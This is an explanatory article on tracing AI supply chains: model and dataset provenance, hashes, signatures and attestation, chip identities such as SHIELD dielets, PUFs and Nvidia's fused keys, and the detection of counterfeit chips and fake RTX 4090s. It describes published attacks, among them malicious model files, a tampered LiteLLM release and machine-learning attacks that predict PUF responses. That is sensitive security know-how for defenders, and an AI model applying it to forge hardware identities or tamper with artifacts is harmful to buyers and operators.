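# Tracing AI Chips, Data and Model Files Through the Supply Chain

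## What is an AI supply chain, and what does tracing it involve?

An AI supply chain is everything that goes into an AI system and the organisations that make, alter, ship and host those inputs. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance shared by New Zealand's NCSC and the security agencies of seven other countries, divides the chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. Tracing means finding out where any of these came from, what happened to it on the way and where it is now. The idea is much older than AI. GS1 (2017), the organisation behind retail barcodes, follows the quality standard ISO 9001 in defining traceability as "the ability to trace the history, application or location of an object".

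A buyer wants tracing to avoid fake chips, an operator wants it to find out why a system failed, and a government may want it to find out which country a shipment of processors ended up in.

### The parts of one system

Take a camera that photographs machined metal parts as they pass along a production line and rejects the scratched ones. It has six components that matter here:

- The image sensor turns light into pixel values. One company may design it and another manufacture it, and a distributor may hold it for months before the camera builder solders it to a board.
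- The accelerator chip is a processor specialised in the arithmetic of neural networks. It runs the model inside the camera.
- The training dataset is a few thousand photographs of good and scratched parts, with labels that people have added by hand.
- The base model is a general image-recognition model that some other organisation trained on a very large collection of pictures and then published.
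- The fine-tuned model file is what the camera builder gets by training the base model further on its own photographs. It contains the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.
- The serving software feeds each picture to the model and passes the verdict to the machine that removes bad parts. It includes an operating system, drivers and a great many libraries.

The builder will probably also store the weights at lower precision (quantization) so that the model fits on the accelerator. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that this produces a new file with different numerical behaviour that often keeps the old name. The differences tend to show in cases near the boundary between two answers, which for the camera are the faint scratches. An engineer who tests the original file in the office may therefore never see a fault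 that occurs in the factory.

### Four things that can be wrong

A component may be counterfeit, meaning that someone sold it as something it is not. For example, a dealer may relabel a used accelerator as new. Files can be counterfeit too. In early 2024, security researchers reported roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that ran malicious code on the machine of anyone who loaded them.

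It may instead be a genuine component that someone tampered with, either while it was being made or after its release. Early in 2026, attackers got into the automated release process of LiteLLM, a software library for calling language models, and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the project's own build system produced that version, so it came from the place users expected.

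A diverted component is genuine and unaltered, but the wrong buyer has it. If a distributor resells an accelerator to a customer whom an export licence excludes, the chip still works normally, and only a record of who has held it can reveal the diversion.

The last possibility is a component that is genuine, unaltered and in the right hands but defective, such as a sensor made in a week when the factory's coating process went wrong. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), makes a similar distinction in software between attacks and vulnerabilities. Its example of an attack is the 2020 SolarWinds case, in which intruders planted a backdoor in the updates of a network-management product. For a vulnerability, it gives Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that came from a feature its developers had added for innocent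 reasons.

No single kind of evidence covers all four of these, so it matters which one an investigator is dealing with. A good identity check exposes a counterfeit, and a comparison with the maker's released version exposes later tampering. Neither helps with a defect, since a defective sensor passes every test of authenticity, but tracing can help the investigator find the other sensors from the same week.

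The categories can also be hard to tell apart. If a stranger slips mislabelled photographs into a public dataset before its publisher releases it, the camera builder's copy will match the publisher's exactly. This looks like a defective dataset to the builder, and only someone with access to the publisher's records can show that it was tampered with.

### Identity, record and check

Tracing a component requires a way to identify it, a record of what has happened to it, and a way to check that a given component is the one the record describes.

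Each component is identified by a tag, such as a serial number on the sensor's package, a number fused into the accelerator's silicon, or a value computed from the model file. The more finely a tag distinguishes items, the more useful it is later. A part number identifies only a design, so if a defect affects one week's production of a sensor and the camera builder recorded only part numbers, the builder has to recall every camera it ever sold with that sensor.

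*Supply Chain Traceability* (Pease, Wallace and colleagues, 2025), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a scheme that fits the camera's hardware well. Each company writes a short entry when it makes, assembles, ships, receives or installs something, and each entry is cryptographically linked to the earlier ones. The sensor maker writes the first entry, the camera builder adds receipt and assembly, and the factory that buys the camera writes the last. NIST's *manufacturing supply chain traceability* slides describe how a buyer then reads the chain in reverse to validate a part, with the final entry tying that part to the place where it is installed. A company may keep these entries in an append-only log, from which nobody can remove an entry undetected.

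Tracing files requires records of a different set of events. For a dataset, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) calls for the exact version of each source, its point of origin, checksums and every transformation applied to the raw data. For a model, the training record matters more than a build log does for ordinary software. A developer who loses a build log can run the build again, but training involves enough randomness that a second run gives different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore argue that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how the model was produced.

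An AI bill of materials gathers these identities into one machine-readable list. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has agreed on minimum contents, which include each model's identifier, hash and lineage; each dataset's hash and provenance; the list author's signature; and a link to a separate hardware list. A list author who has no access to the model file should enter its hash as unknown. The camera builder could fill in most of this for its own fine-tuned model but little for the base model.

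It is easy to forget to check that a record belongs to the item it comes with, because a complete and honest record looks convincing by itself. But a dealer can move a label from one chip to another, which leaves an accurate record attached to the wrong chip. With model files, anyone can confirm in seconds that a file is the one on the list, but it is hard to confirm that the list truthfully describes how someone made the file.

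### Hash, signature, certificate, attestation

Four cryptographic tools do most of the checking.

A hash is a short value computed from a file. In practice, any change to the file changes the hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the word "hello" gives a value beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3. The full value has 64 characters, whether the input is one word or a model of many gigabytes. If the camera builder records the hash of its model file on the day of release, a technician in the factory can compute the hash of the copy there years later, and a match means the two files are identical. A match does not show whether the original file was sound. New Zealand's NCSC similarly warns that hashes and signatures can check a copy of a dataset against its source but cannot detect changes made before the source published it.

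A hash posted next to a file gives little protection against an intruder who can replace both. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher of the base model signs the file with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and that it has not changed since. An intruder who swaps the file cannot produce a matching signature without the private key. According to NIST's *digital signature* glossary entry, a signature supports origin authentication, integrity and non-repudiation, which means that the signer cannot credibly deny having signed.

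The camera builder still has to check whose public key it has, because an impostor can make a pair of keys and put a well-known company's name on them. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, organisation or device. Bodies called certificate authorities normally issue certificates, according to *Digital signatures*, an introduction from the engineering association IEEE. The builder checks the authority's signature on the certificate, takes the publisher's key from it, and uses that key to check the model. A chip maker can also issue a separate certificate for a key inside each chip.

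An attestation is a signed statement about a component's identity, state or making, which comes from the hardware itself or from the system that built the component. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, describe the first kind with three roles. A device produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against known good values, and a third party relies on the result to make a decision. In the camera it might go like this:

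1. At power-on, code in read-only memory measures the next program to start, usually by computing its hash, and signs the result.
2. That program measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can do the same for the serving software.
3. The camera sends the signed measurements to a verifier, which compares them with those of the versions the builder released.
4. The factory's network admits the camera, or refuses it.

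Each layer measures the one above before handing over control, so no program after the first has to measure itself. Birkholz and colleagues also mention a similar use, in which a manufacturer ships its model encrypted and releases the key only to devices that pass.

The second kind describes how something was made. After fine-tuning, the builder's training system could sign a statement that the model file came from a particular base model and dataset, with their hashes, on a certain day. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish this from a bill of materials, which lists what is in a product but not the tools and steps that made it. The statement is only as trustworthy as the system that signs it, because an attacker who controls the training machines can have them sign a plausible account of a sabotaged run. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that attestation changes what must be trusted but doesn't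 remove the need for trust.

### Backward and forward

Suppose the camera begins to let scratched parts through. Backward tracing starts from that fault and looks for its source by identifying which model file was running, which dataset and base model it came from, which sensor took the pictures, and who supplied each of them. Forward tracing starts from a component known to be bad and looks for every system that contains it. One often leads to the other. For example, if the builder traces the missed scratches to a batch of mislabelled photographs, they will want to know which other cameras run models trained on the same batch.

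Tracing backward and tracing forward depend on different people's records. A company traces a component backward by asking its suppliers, with whom it usually has a contract. To trace one forward, it needs to know who its customers are and who their customers are, and often nobody has recorded this when the component is a free download.

LAION-5B is a public dataset of about five billion captioned images that developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it and recommended that developers retire the models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that no software connected the dataset to the models made from it, so nobody could list them all.

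The lineage of an AI model also branches more than a parts list does. A developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one, or average the weights of several models into a new one. A flaw in any of the original models may then appear in the new one, so an investigator tracing the flaw to its source has to follow every branch.

### How large the chain is

Cesarano and Monperrus measured only the software part of the supply chain. They listed the roles that software plays in building and running an AI system, found open-source projects for each role, and kept the 48 projects for which a primary source documented real production use. These projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other packages that their developers chose to rely on. Following the dependencies of those dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. All of this software comes to about 392 million lines of code, of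 which the 48 projects themselves account for 82.6 million, or about a fifth.

The count is probably low for this collection of projects. The researchers traced only the first layer of dependencies for components written in C and C++, and they left out links that arise only when the software runs, such as those to graphics drivers. But no single product uses all 48 projects. An inspection camera, for example, does not need a database for searching documents. The figure is best read as a sign of how quickly dependencies multiply. A person who can list six components by hand could hardly do the same for the packages underneath the sixth.

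From the same analysis they identify four gaps between what ordinary software can do and what AI systems can do:

- Verifiability: nobody can repeat a training run and get identical weights, so a matching hash shows that a model file is unchanged but not that the stated procedure produced it.
- Versioning: parts of an AI system depend on exact versions of one another in ways that no file declares and no tool enforces, so an operator cannot reliably restore a combination that used to work.
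- Observability: an AI system that goes wrong tends to keep running and to give plausible answers, and present monitoring does not tie a change in behaviour to the component that caused it.
- Traceability: a model can have many parents in many organisations, and the existing formats for signed build records cannot represent such a family tree.

These gaps affect some systems more than others. The camera's builder has the model file and can keep every version of it, which makes the versioning gap manageable. The gap is much harder to manage for a company whose product sends requests to another firm's model over the internet. Cesarano and Monperrus cite tests in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, with no public list of changes and no earlier version to go back to.

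Traceability is the gap that better engineering alone is least likely to close, because suppliers have reasons to withhold information. Their training methods may be trade secrets, their data licences may forbid disclosure, and disclosing what they used may expose them to lawsuits. NIST's *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* announcement, from September 2026, presents a partial solution for manufactured goods, in which suppliers use secure links to verify a product without revealing how they make it. Suppliers still have to take part, and the G7's minimum list for AI is voluntary. Voluntary documentation has a poor record so far. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites a study of more than 1,800 text datasets in which the hosting sites omitted the licence, one of the simplest facts about a dataset, in over 70% of cases.

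## How can a chip carry an identity that is hard to copy?

Manufacturers can identify a chip in several ways, which differ mainly in how hard it is to give one chip's identity to another. This table lists them from weakest to strongest.

| Identity | What it takes to read | What it takes to copy or move |
|---|---|---|
| Printed label | An eye or a phone camera | A printer to copy it, or peeling it off to move it |
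| Laser mark | A magnifying glass | Resurfacing the package and marking it again |
| Serial number fused into the silicon | Power, and software that can query the chip | Control of the software that reports the number, or a fake chip built to report it |
| Separate tag chip | A radio reader and a server | Extracting the tag's secret key, or moving the tag intact |
| Physically unclonable function | Power, and reference readings from the factory | A program that predicts the readings, or probing inside the chip |
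| Private key fused into the device | Power, a driver and the maker's certificates | Extracting the key from the silicon |

### Labels, laser marks and fused numbers

Labels and laser marks work well for telling batches apart among honest companies, but they give little protection against a dealer who profits from changing them. DARPA (2014), the research agency of the US Defense Department, listed counterfeits it wanted to stop, including used parts sold as new, factory rejects sold as good, and parts marked with a later date or a higher reliability grade than their true one. In each case the silicon came from the real maker and only the description was false. In Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019), DARPA programme manager Serge Leef said that recycled parts are very difficult to tell from new ones, so buyers often don't know they have them.

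A fused serial number is harder to change. The chip's maker writes the number during testing by permanently altering tiny links in the silicon, so it stays with the chip through any change of label or package. An operator can also easily collect the serial numbers of thousands of accelerators over a network without opening any servers.

A serial number is a weak identity because it isn't secret. It is normally read through firmware and a driver, and whoever controls those can return another chip's number. The copied number then appears in two places, but only someone who learns of both will notice.

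### SHIELD

A secret key can give a chip an identity that is hard to copy if the chip can use the key in a calculation without revealing it. Most chips have no such key, and in 2014 DARPA began a programme called SHIELD (Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense) to add one by placing a second, tiny chip, called a dielet, in an ordinary chip's package. The dielet was to measure 100 by 100 micrometres, with each side about the width of a human hair, and to cost less than a cent. DARPA (2015) set further targets: up to 100,000 transistors, on-board encryption, two-way radio, tamper sensors, and a power draw below 50 microwatts, which the dielet would harvest without a battery. Defense One's *DARPA doubles down on anti-counterfeiting program* (2015) reports contracts worth $12.3 million for Northrop Grumman, $6.8 million for SRI International and $4.1 million for Draper Laboratory.

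Military & Aerospace Electronics' *SRI International joins Northrop and Draper to safeguard military from counterfeit electronics* described how a check would run:

1. Somebody holds a reader against the part, and a phone uploads the dielet's serial number to a central server.
2. The server sends back a challenge, which anyone may see.
3. The dielet encrypts the challenge with its secret key and returns the result, along with sensor readings that could indicate tampering, such as exposure to light.
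4. The server holds a copy of the key, so it can work out what the result should have been.

An eavesdropper gains nothing from recording this exchange as long as the server sends a different challenge next time.

*SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) reports that SRI made a working dielet of the intended size, 30 micrometres thick, with its own 256-bit key. SRI also embedded one in the package of a programmable chip from Xilinx. A complete check took one to two seconds, and the equipment was mostly a phone and a rented cloud server.

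The dielet has no electrical connection to the chip it is meant to authenticate. A successful check therefore authenticates the tag, and it authenticates the chip beneath only if nobody has moved the tag. To guard against this, DARPA designed the dielet to be fragile. In AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, Leef said that it would detect heating or X-rays, and that an attempt to remove it would either destroy it or set off its sensors. These are the designers' claims, and only hostile testing could confirm them.

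By the time of that article, the teams had reached technology readiness level 6, a working prototype in a realistic setting. Leef still gave the price as under a cent, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security chips, and was looking for companies to take over the technology. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* page now marks the programme as complete and names no resulting product. Fitting and supporting the dielets was probably always a bigger obstacle than their price. Under SRI's supply plan, a chip maker would send its products to a separate facility to have dielets fitted, and somebody would have to run the server for as long as the parts were in use.

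### Physically unclonable functions

SRI's dielet kept its key in memory, which a determined thief can sometimes read. A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that stores no secret. Its output depends on microscopic differences between chips that no factory can control, so even the maker cannot produce two alike.

The arbiter PUF is the most studied design and shows how this works. Two electrical signals race along parallel paths through, say, 64 stages. In theory the paths are equally fast, but in practice each stage is a tiny bit faster on one side. A chip is identified like this:

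1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends 64 bits. Each bit determines whether the two paths cross at one of the stages, so each challenge sets up a different race.
2. **Response.** A small circuit at the end outputs 0 or 1, depending on which signal arrives first. The verifier sends 128 challenges to get a response of 128 bits.
3. **Enrolment.** Before the chip leaves the factory, the maker has already put many challenges to it and stored the responses in a database.
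4. **Comparison.** The verifier picks challenges from the database, counts the bits in which the new response differs from the stored one, and accepts the chip if the count is low enough.

Step 4 has to tolerate errors because some races are nearly tied, and heat, a change in voltage or ageing can change the winner. *Modeling of Physical Unclonable Functions (PUF)* (Ferens, Dushku and Kosta, 2025), a review of 222 papers, gives the ideal values. Repeated readings of one chip should agree in 100% of bits, and readings of two different chips should differ in 50%. If two chips differed in 100% of bits, anyone could get the second chip's response by inverting the first's.

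### Setting the threshold

Suppose that later readings of a chip differ from its enrolled response in 5% of bits on average, and that responses from two different chips differ in 50%. The 5% is realistic, since *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) cites measurements in which a 45 °C change in temperature altered 4.57% of an arbiter PUF's responses and a 2% change in voltage altered 2.16%.

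With 128 bits, the genuine chip will differ from its record in 6.4 bits on average, and a different chip in 64. The threshold should lie somewhere between. If each bit goes wrong independently of the others, the number of differing bits follows a binomial distribution, and both error rates can be calculated exactly. For a threshold of 25 bits:

- The verifier wrongly rejects the genuine chip if 26 or more bits differ. The probability is the sum, for k from 26 to 128, of C(128, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(128−k), where C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 128. This comes to about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in a billion.
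- The verifier wrongly accepts a different chip if 25 or fewer bits differ. The probability is the sum, for k from 0 to 25, of C(128, k) ÷ 2^128. This comes to about 9.7 × 10⁻¹³, or one in a trillion.

Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other:

| Most differing bits allowed | Genuine chip rejected | Different chip accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 20 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
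| 25 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 30 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

These margins are wide enough for large databases. If a verifier compares an unknown chip against a million enrolled ones at a threshold of 25, the chance that any of them matches by accident is about one in a million.

But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If a hot server pushes the error rate from 5% to 15%, a threshold of 25 rejects 6.4% of genuine chips. Real bits are also not quite independent, because heat affects all of them at once. A maker should therefore measure the error rates on real chips at the extremes of temperature and age.

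The calculation also assumes that an impostor can only guess. A program that predicts each bit with 90% accuracy would get about 13 of the 128 wrong and pass this test more than 99.9% of the time.

### Learning to predict the responses

A program that predicts the responses of a plain arbiter PUF is easy to make. The winner of each race depends on a sum of small delays, and the challenge determines which count as positive and which as negative. A 64-stage circuit therefore has only 65 unknown numbers. An attacker who has seen enough challenges and their responses can estimate all 65 and calculate the responses to other challenges.

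Rührmair and colleagues found that this takes roughly 0.5 × (k + 1) ÷ ε challenge-response pairs, where k is the number of stages and ε is the share of wrong predictions the attacker will accept. For 64 stages and 1% errors, the formula gives 3,250 pairs. In their simulations, 2,555 were enough, and the calculation took 0.13 seconds on a PC worth less than €1,000. The attack also works on manufactured chips, for which *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports 90% accuracy from 500 pairs.

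An attacker can get the pairs by holding the chip for a short time or by listening in on identity checks that send them unencrypted. If each check sends 128 pairs, four checks would supply just over 500.

Designers have usually responded by making the circuit less regular. In an XOR arbiter PUF, several arbiter circuits process the same challenge in parallel, and the chip outputs only whether the number of 1s among their results is odd or even. Rührmair and colleagues needed 12,000 challenge-response pairs and under four minutes to predict a simulated combination of four circuits with 99% accuracy, but 200,000 pairs and 31 hours for six.

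Each added circuit makes errors more likely, which limits how many a designer can use. If each of six circuits changes its result 5% of the time, their combined result changes 23% of the time. About 30 of 128 bits would then change, so the average genuine chip would fail the 25-bit threshold in the example above.

Attacks have also improved. *Breaking XOR Arbiter PUFs with Chosen Challenge Attack* (2023) tested combinations of up to nine circuits on real programmable chips and predicted the output of each of the nine with more than 96% accuracy. The attacker had to choose the challenges and needed about 57 hours to collect 75,000 challenge-response pairs, after which the modelling took two or three minutes. Predictions of the combined output would be less accurate than those for each circuit, because small errors across the nine circuits compound.

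The Interpose PUF, proposed in 2018, feeds the output of one XOR circuit into the middle of another. Wisiol, Seifert and colleagues showed in *Splitting the Interpose PUF* (2020) that attacking it takes about as long as attacking the larger of its two halves. *Design and Evaluate Recomposited OR-AND-XOR-PUF* (2021) mixes three ways of combining the circuits. With five to seven circuits, this roughly doubled or tripled the number of challenge-response pairs an attacker needed, and with eight it raised the number about elevenfold, to 20 million. This helps against an eavesdropper, but less against someone who physically has the chip, because many of these circuits can answer millions of challenges a second.

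A design may remain unbroken only because the attacks tried against it were limited. *A New Security Boundary of Component Differentially Challenged XOR PUFs* (2022), for example, counted an attack as a failure if it could not reach 90% accuracy with 100 million simulated challenge-response pairs and 48 hours of training.

Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, want to replace this cycle with a calculation. They simulate about a million random chips of one design, keep those that match the pairs an attacker has seen, and measure how far the remaining chips' answers to a new challenge are skewed towards one value. For the configurable tristate PUF, which no published attack has broken, they find a skew after a single pair. They conclude that the design is insecure and that somebody will eventually build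 the attack. That conclusion may be too strong, because their measure covers what the pairs reveal in principle but not how much computation an attacker would need to exploit it, so the result is better read as a warning.

Another defence against modelling is to keep the responses inside the chip. Rührmair and colleagues note that hashing the output before it leaves the circuit defeats modelling by anyone who cannot probe the internal signals. Alternatively, the chip can use a PUF with one fixed response and turn that response into an ordinary cryptographic key. A modelling program then has no data to learn from, because the only response never leaves the chip. A common source for such a response is the pattern of 0s and 1s that a memory block settles into at power-on.

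Errors matter more when a PUF is used in this way, because a verifier can tolerate 25 wrong bits but a key with one wrong bit is useless. The chip therefore has to store extra data for correcting errors. Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, lists the exposure of that data among the main problems for PUFs, along with unstable readings and leaks through side channels such as power use. Ferens and colleagues also describe how researchers deliberately aged memory cells to change their power-on pattern. A dishonest manufacturer could use this technique to choose a secret that is supposed to be random.

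### Nvidia's fused key

Nvidia stores a private key in each of its recent data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI training. The GPU signs with this key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A SHIELD server had to hold a copy of every dielet's secret, but Nvidia's design has no central store of secrets to steal. Nvidia publishes few details of the system, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced them together for the H100 from patents, open-source driver code and intercepted messages.

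During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the silicon, where only one security processor on the GPU can reach it. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which signs reports. Five certificates link that key to Nvidia:

- The attestation certificate contains the public half of the attestation key. The GPU signs this certificate with its device identity key.
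- The device identity certificate identifies this one GPU, and an Nvidia provisioning authority signs it.
- The provisioner, model and root certificates lead from that authority up to Nvidia's root, which signs itself and is the starting point for trust.

A customer's verification program then does the following:

1. It collects the first two certificates from the GPU and the other three from the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
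2. It checks the signatures and asks an Nvidia service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests a report from the GPU and checks the signature. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of a measured component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
4. It downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for that version of the driver and firmware, and compares them with the report. Any mismatch means the GPU is not in the expected state.

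If everything matches, the customer knows that the report was signed with a key Nvidia certified as belonging to a real GPU, and that the measured firmware is what Nvidia released. A dealer who relabels an older card as an H100 cannot pass this check.

This check is designed to detect counterfeit chips and altered firmware. A used, defective or smuggled H100 passes because it has a valid key and correct firmware. An attacker who extracted a GPU's key could sign any report they liked. Gu and colleagues say the system is not meant to resist physical attacks of that kind, such as opening the package to probe its connections.

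The report also does not show whether the rest of the server is genuine. The GPU's protection depends on a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts so that the server's owner cannot read it. An intruder who gets into that virtual machine undermines the GPU's guarantees too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) therefore describes checking two statements together, one from the Intel processor about the virtual machine and one from the GPU. Neither statement covers the other parts of the server, such as its storage and network cards. The design treats those parts as untrustworthy and encrypts the data that passes through them, which protects the data but does not show a buyer whether the parts are counterfeit.

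All of this also depends on trusting Nvidia. Gu and colleagues could not inspect the closed firmware that makes the reports, and sources disagreed about which of the GPU's internal processors produces them. They also found 1,042 control fields that the server's owner could still read in confidential mode, and there is no public documentation of what most such fields do.

Confidential mode slows workloads only slightly for most customers. Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads on Nvidia's newer B200 with the mode on and off. Well-configured systems lost 1–3% of throughput when serving language models and 10–13% when training on eight GPUs. Badly configured systems lost 30–40%.

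### Identifying a GPU by its timing

Many rented GPUs, especially consumer cards, offer the customer no signed report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, June 2026) proposes a way to identify these GPUs without a key or help from Nvidia.

A GPU contains many small processors, some farther from a given piece of memory than others. The customer runs a program that has each processor in turn read from a set of memory addresses, and records how many clock cycles each read takes. The resulting map of delays reflects the chip's layout. The program summarizes the map, then hashes the summary together with its own code and settings to make a small certificate. A verifier can check the certificate later without a GPU. The certificate can also include network delays as evidence of the machine's location.

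Alpay and Alpay tried this on five rented GPUs. The map was very stable. They kept an RTX 5090 fully busy for six hours and took 358 snapshots, in which a typical processor's delay varied by 0.09 cycles and every map had a correlation above 0.999 with the first. They could also recognise types of GPU:

- An older V100 showed a single memory region.
- An H200 had two groups of 66 processors, with a penalty of 31 cycles for reading across the divide.
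- A B200, which consists of two pieces of silicon in one package, had two groups of 74 and a penalty of 30 cycles, or 15.5 billionths of a second.

Alpay and Alpay tested one RTX 5090 and one RTX PRO 6000, and a classifier assigned every processor's delays to the right card. This is good evidence that a customer can tell when a provider has supplied the wrong type of GPU. The evidence that a customer can identify an individual GPU is much weaker. The two cards are different products with 170 and 188 processors, so a customer could tell them apart by counting processors. Distinguishing two cards of the same model is harder, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

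Another difficulty is that the certificate contains hashes but no signature, and the map is not secret, since any customer who rents the card can measure it. A provider who controls the server might therefore save the map from a good card and submit it in place of a worse card's output, and the hashes would still be consistent. A PUF with many challenges makes such a replay harder because the verifier can send a new challenge each time.

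Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that their method cannot show what firmware a GPU is running and that a provider can refuse to run the program. They recommend using the manufacturer's attestation wherever it is available. The first measurement is also a weak point, because a customer who enrols whatever card the provider supplies on the first day can later confirm only that it is still the same card.

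## How are counterfeit and altered chips found without a reliable tag?

Many chips have no secret key, and a dealer can change a label or copy a serial number. A buyer with no better evidence has to examine the chip itself, and what to look for depends on what the seller did to it.

Counterfeit chips fall into five main kinds:

| Kind | What the buyer receives | What usually exposes it |
|---|---|---|
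| Recycled | A genuine chip from scrapped equipment, sold as new | Visual inspection, ageing measurements |
| Relabelled | A genuine chip with a false model, grade or date | Surface and solvent tests, performance tests, opening the package |
| Overproduced | A genuine chip that a factory made beyond its order and sold on the side | Production records (physical tests rarely help) |
| Cloned | An unauthorised copy of another company's design | Opening the package, performance tests |
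| Fake | An empty package, a dummy or an unrelated chip | X-ray, or any attempt to use it |

The kinds overlap, since a dealer who recycles a chip will often relabel it with a recent date too.

### The tests

Visual inspection comes first because it is cheap. An inspector with a microscope looks for scratched or re-coated leads, crooked lettering, and a top surface whose texture differs from the underside. A difference in texture suggests that someone sanded off the old marks and painted over the damage. A solvent may dissolve the paint. An X-ray then shows, without harming the chip, whether the package contains any silicon, how big it is and how its wires run. The inspector needs a known genuine chip for comparison.

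Electrical tests check whether a chip meets the specifications in its data sheet. They need to cover the extremes of those specifications, because a chip that its maker graded for 70 °C and someone relabelled for 125 °C may still work perfectly at room temperature.

Ageing measurements work because transistors switch slightly more slowly after long use. New chips also differ from one another in speed, so simply comparing a chip's speed with that of a new one identifies only heavily used chips. Some designers therefore build in two identical small circuits, one that runs whenever the chip is on and one that stays off. The difference between their speeds indicates how long the chip has been in use.

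The last resort is to open the package with acid or a laser and look at the silicon, which often carries the maker's marks. This usually destroys the chip, so laboratories open only a few chips from each batch.

The results can be ambiguous. The trade publication I-Connect007 describes a batch with defects that could have come from counterfeiting or from pre-tinning, a fresh coat of solder that the customer required for parts stored longer than three years. Investigators had to identify subtle differences between the suspect parts and authentic ones.

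Overproduced chips are the hardest for any laboratory to detect, because they are made in the right factory from the right design. Comparing the number of parts on sale with the number made can reveal overproduction that examination misses. Akhoundov, in *2025 Annual Report*, mentions a connector maker, Omnetics, which learned that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had made.

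### How many counterfeits people report

Akhoundov's figures come from ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from across the electronics industry. ERAI recorded 748 suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts in 2025, down from 1,055 in 2024. Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* gives the 2024 total as the highest since 2015. Much of the fall is due to a single batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in May 2024. Excluding that batch, the number fell by about 7%.

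About 69% of the parts reported in 2025 were suspected counterfeits, and the rest failed to meet their specifications in some other way. Obsolete parts made up 60% of reports and parts still in production made up 36%, so buying only current models is not a reliable defence. Programmable logic chips, which customers configure for their own purposes, were the most common type.

Of the suspected counterfeits, 24% had passed an electrical test and 12% had failed one, so two thirds of those with a known result had passed. Akhoundov thinks the true pass rate is higher, because people tend to leave successful tests out of their reports. But it could also be lower, because ERAI classes a part as merely nonconforming if a failed electrical test is the only evidence against it, so the count leaves out some counterfeits that failed. In either case, a laboratory that runs only electrical tests will miss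 many recycled and relabelled chips, because those are real chips that work.

The database is less useful for estimating how common counterfeits are. Independent distributors sent 48% of the reports and test laboratories 32%, while the original component makers sent only 4%. Worldwide chip sales rose by more than 25% in 2025 with no matching rise in reports. Akhoundov suggests that this is partly because high-end AI components, which accounted for about 35% of the growth, are harder to counterfeit because they are complex and tightly regulated. That is plausible, but another possible reason is that large buyers of these chips tend to buy from the maker or its approved partners, while ERAI's reports come mostly from people who deal in the open market.

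### The fake RTX 4090s of 2026

The RTX 4090 is an Nvidia gaming card that can also run AI models. Nvidia has stopped making it, but good ones still sell for well over $1,500, which makes it attractive to forgers. Repairers and dealers described at least three fakes in 2026.

The earliest case was the most elaborate. According to heise online's *Almost perfect forgery*, the US repairer Northwestrepair received a dead card that a customer had bought on eBay. The circuit board came from a real Asus RTX 4090, but the GPU was from the previous generation and was wired differently, so it could not work on that board. Someone had marked the GPU "AD102-300-A1", the name of the 4090's chip, and had sanded and relabelled the memory chips. The card gave no picture, and measurements showed many short circuits. Under a microscope, the repairer found a spot of glue, some missing components, and capacitors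 arranged as on the older chip. He concluded that only a graphics card factory could do work of this quality.

In June, a Chinese hardware dealer known as Brother Zhang paid 1,500 yuan, about $220, for a second-hand graphics card whose GPU was a piece of plastic. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) reports that the chip name was correct, but the lettering was in the wrong style and the date code was for 2030. *Scammers Now Selling Fake NVIDIA RTX Graphics Cards With Glued-Down Plastic GPUs* (Mujtaba, 2026) adds that a QR code was missing, the surrounding capacitors were in the wrong places, and the surface felt different from silicon. The memory chips were also useless, though TechSpot describes them as fake and Mujtaba as scrap.

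Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a third case, from October. A Russian repair specialist's customer had bought a bare board to repair, and both the GPU and the memory turned out to be dummies.

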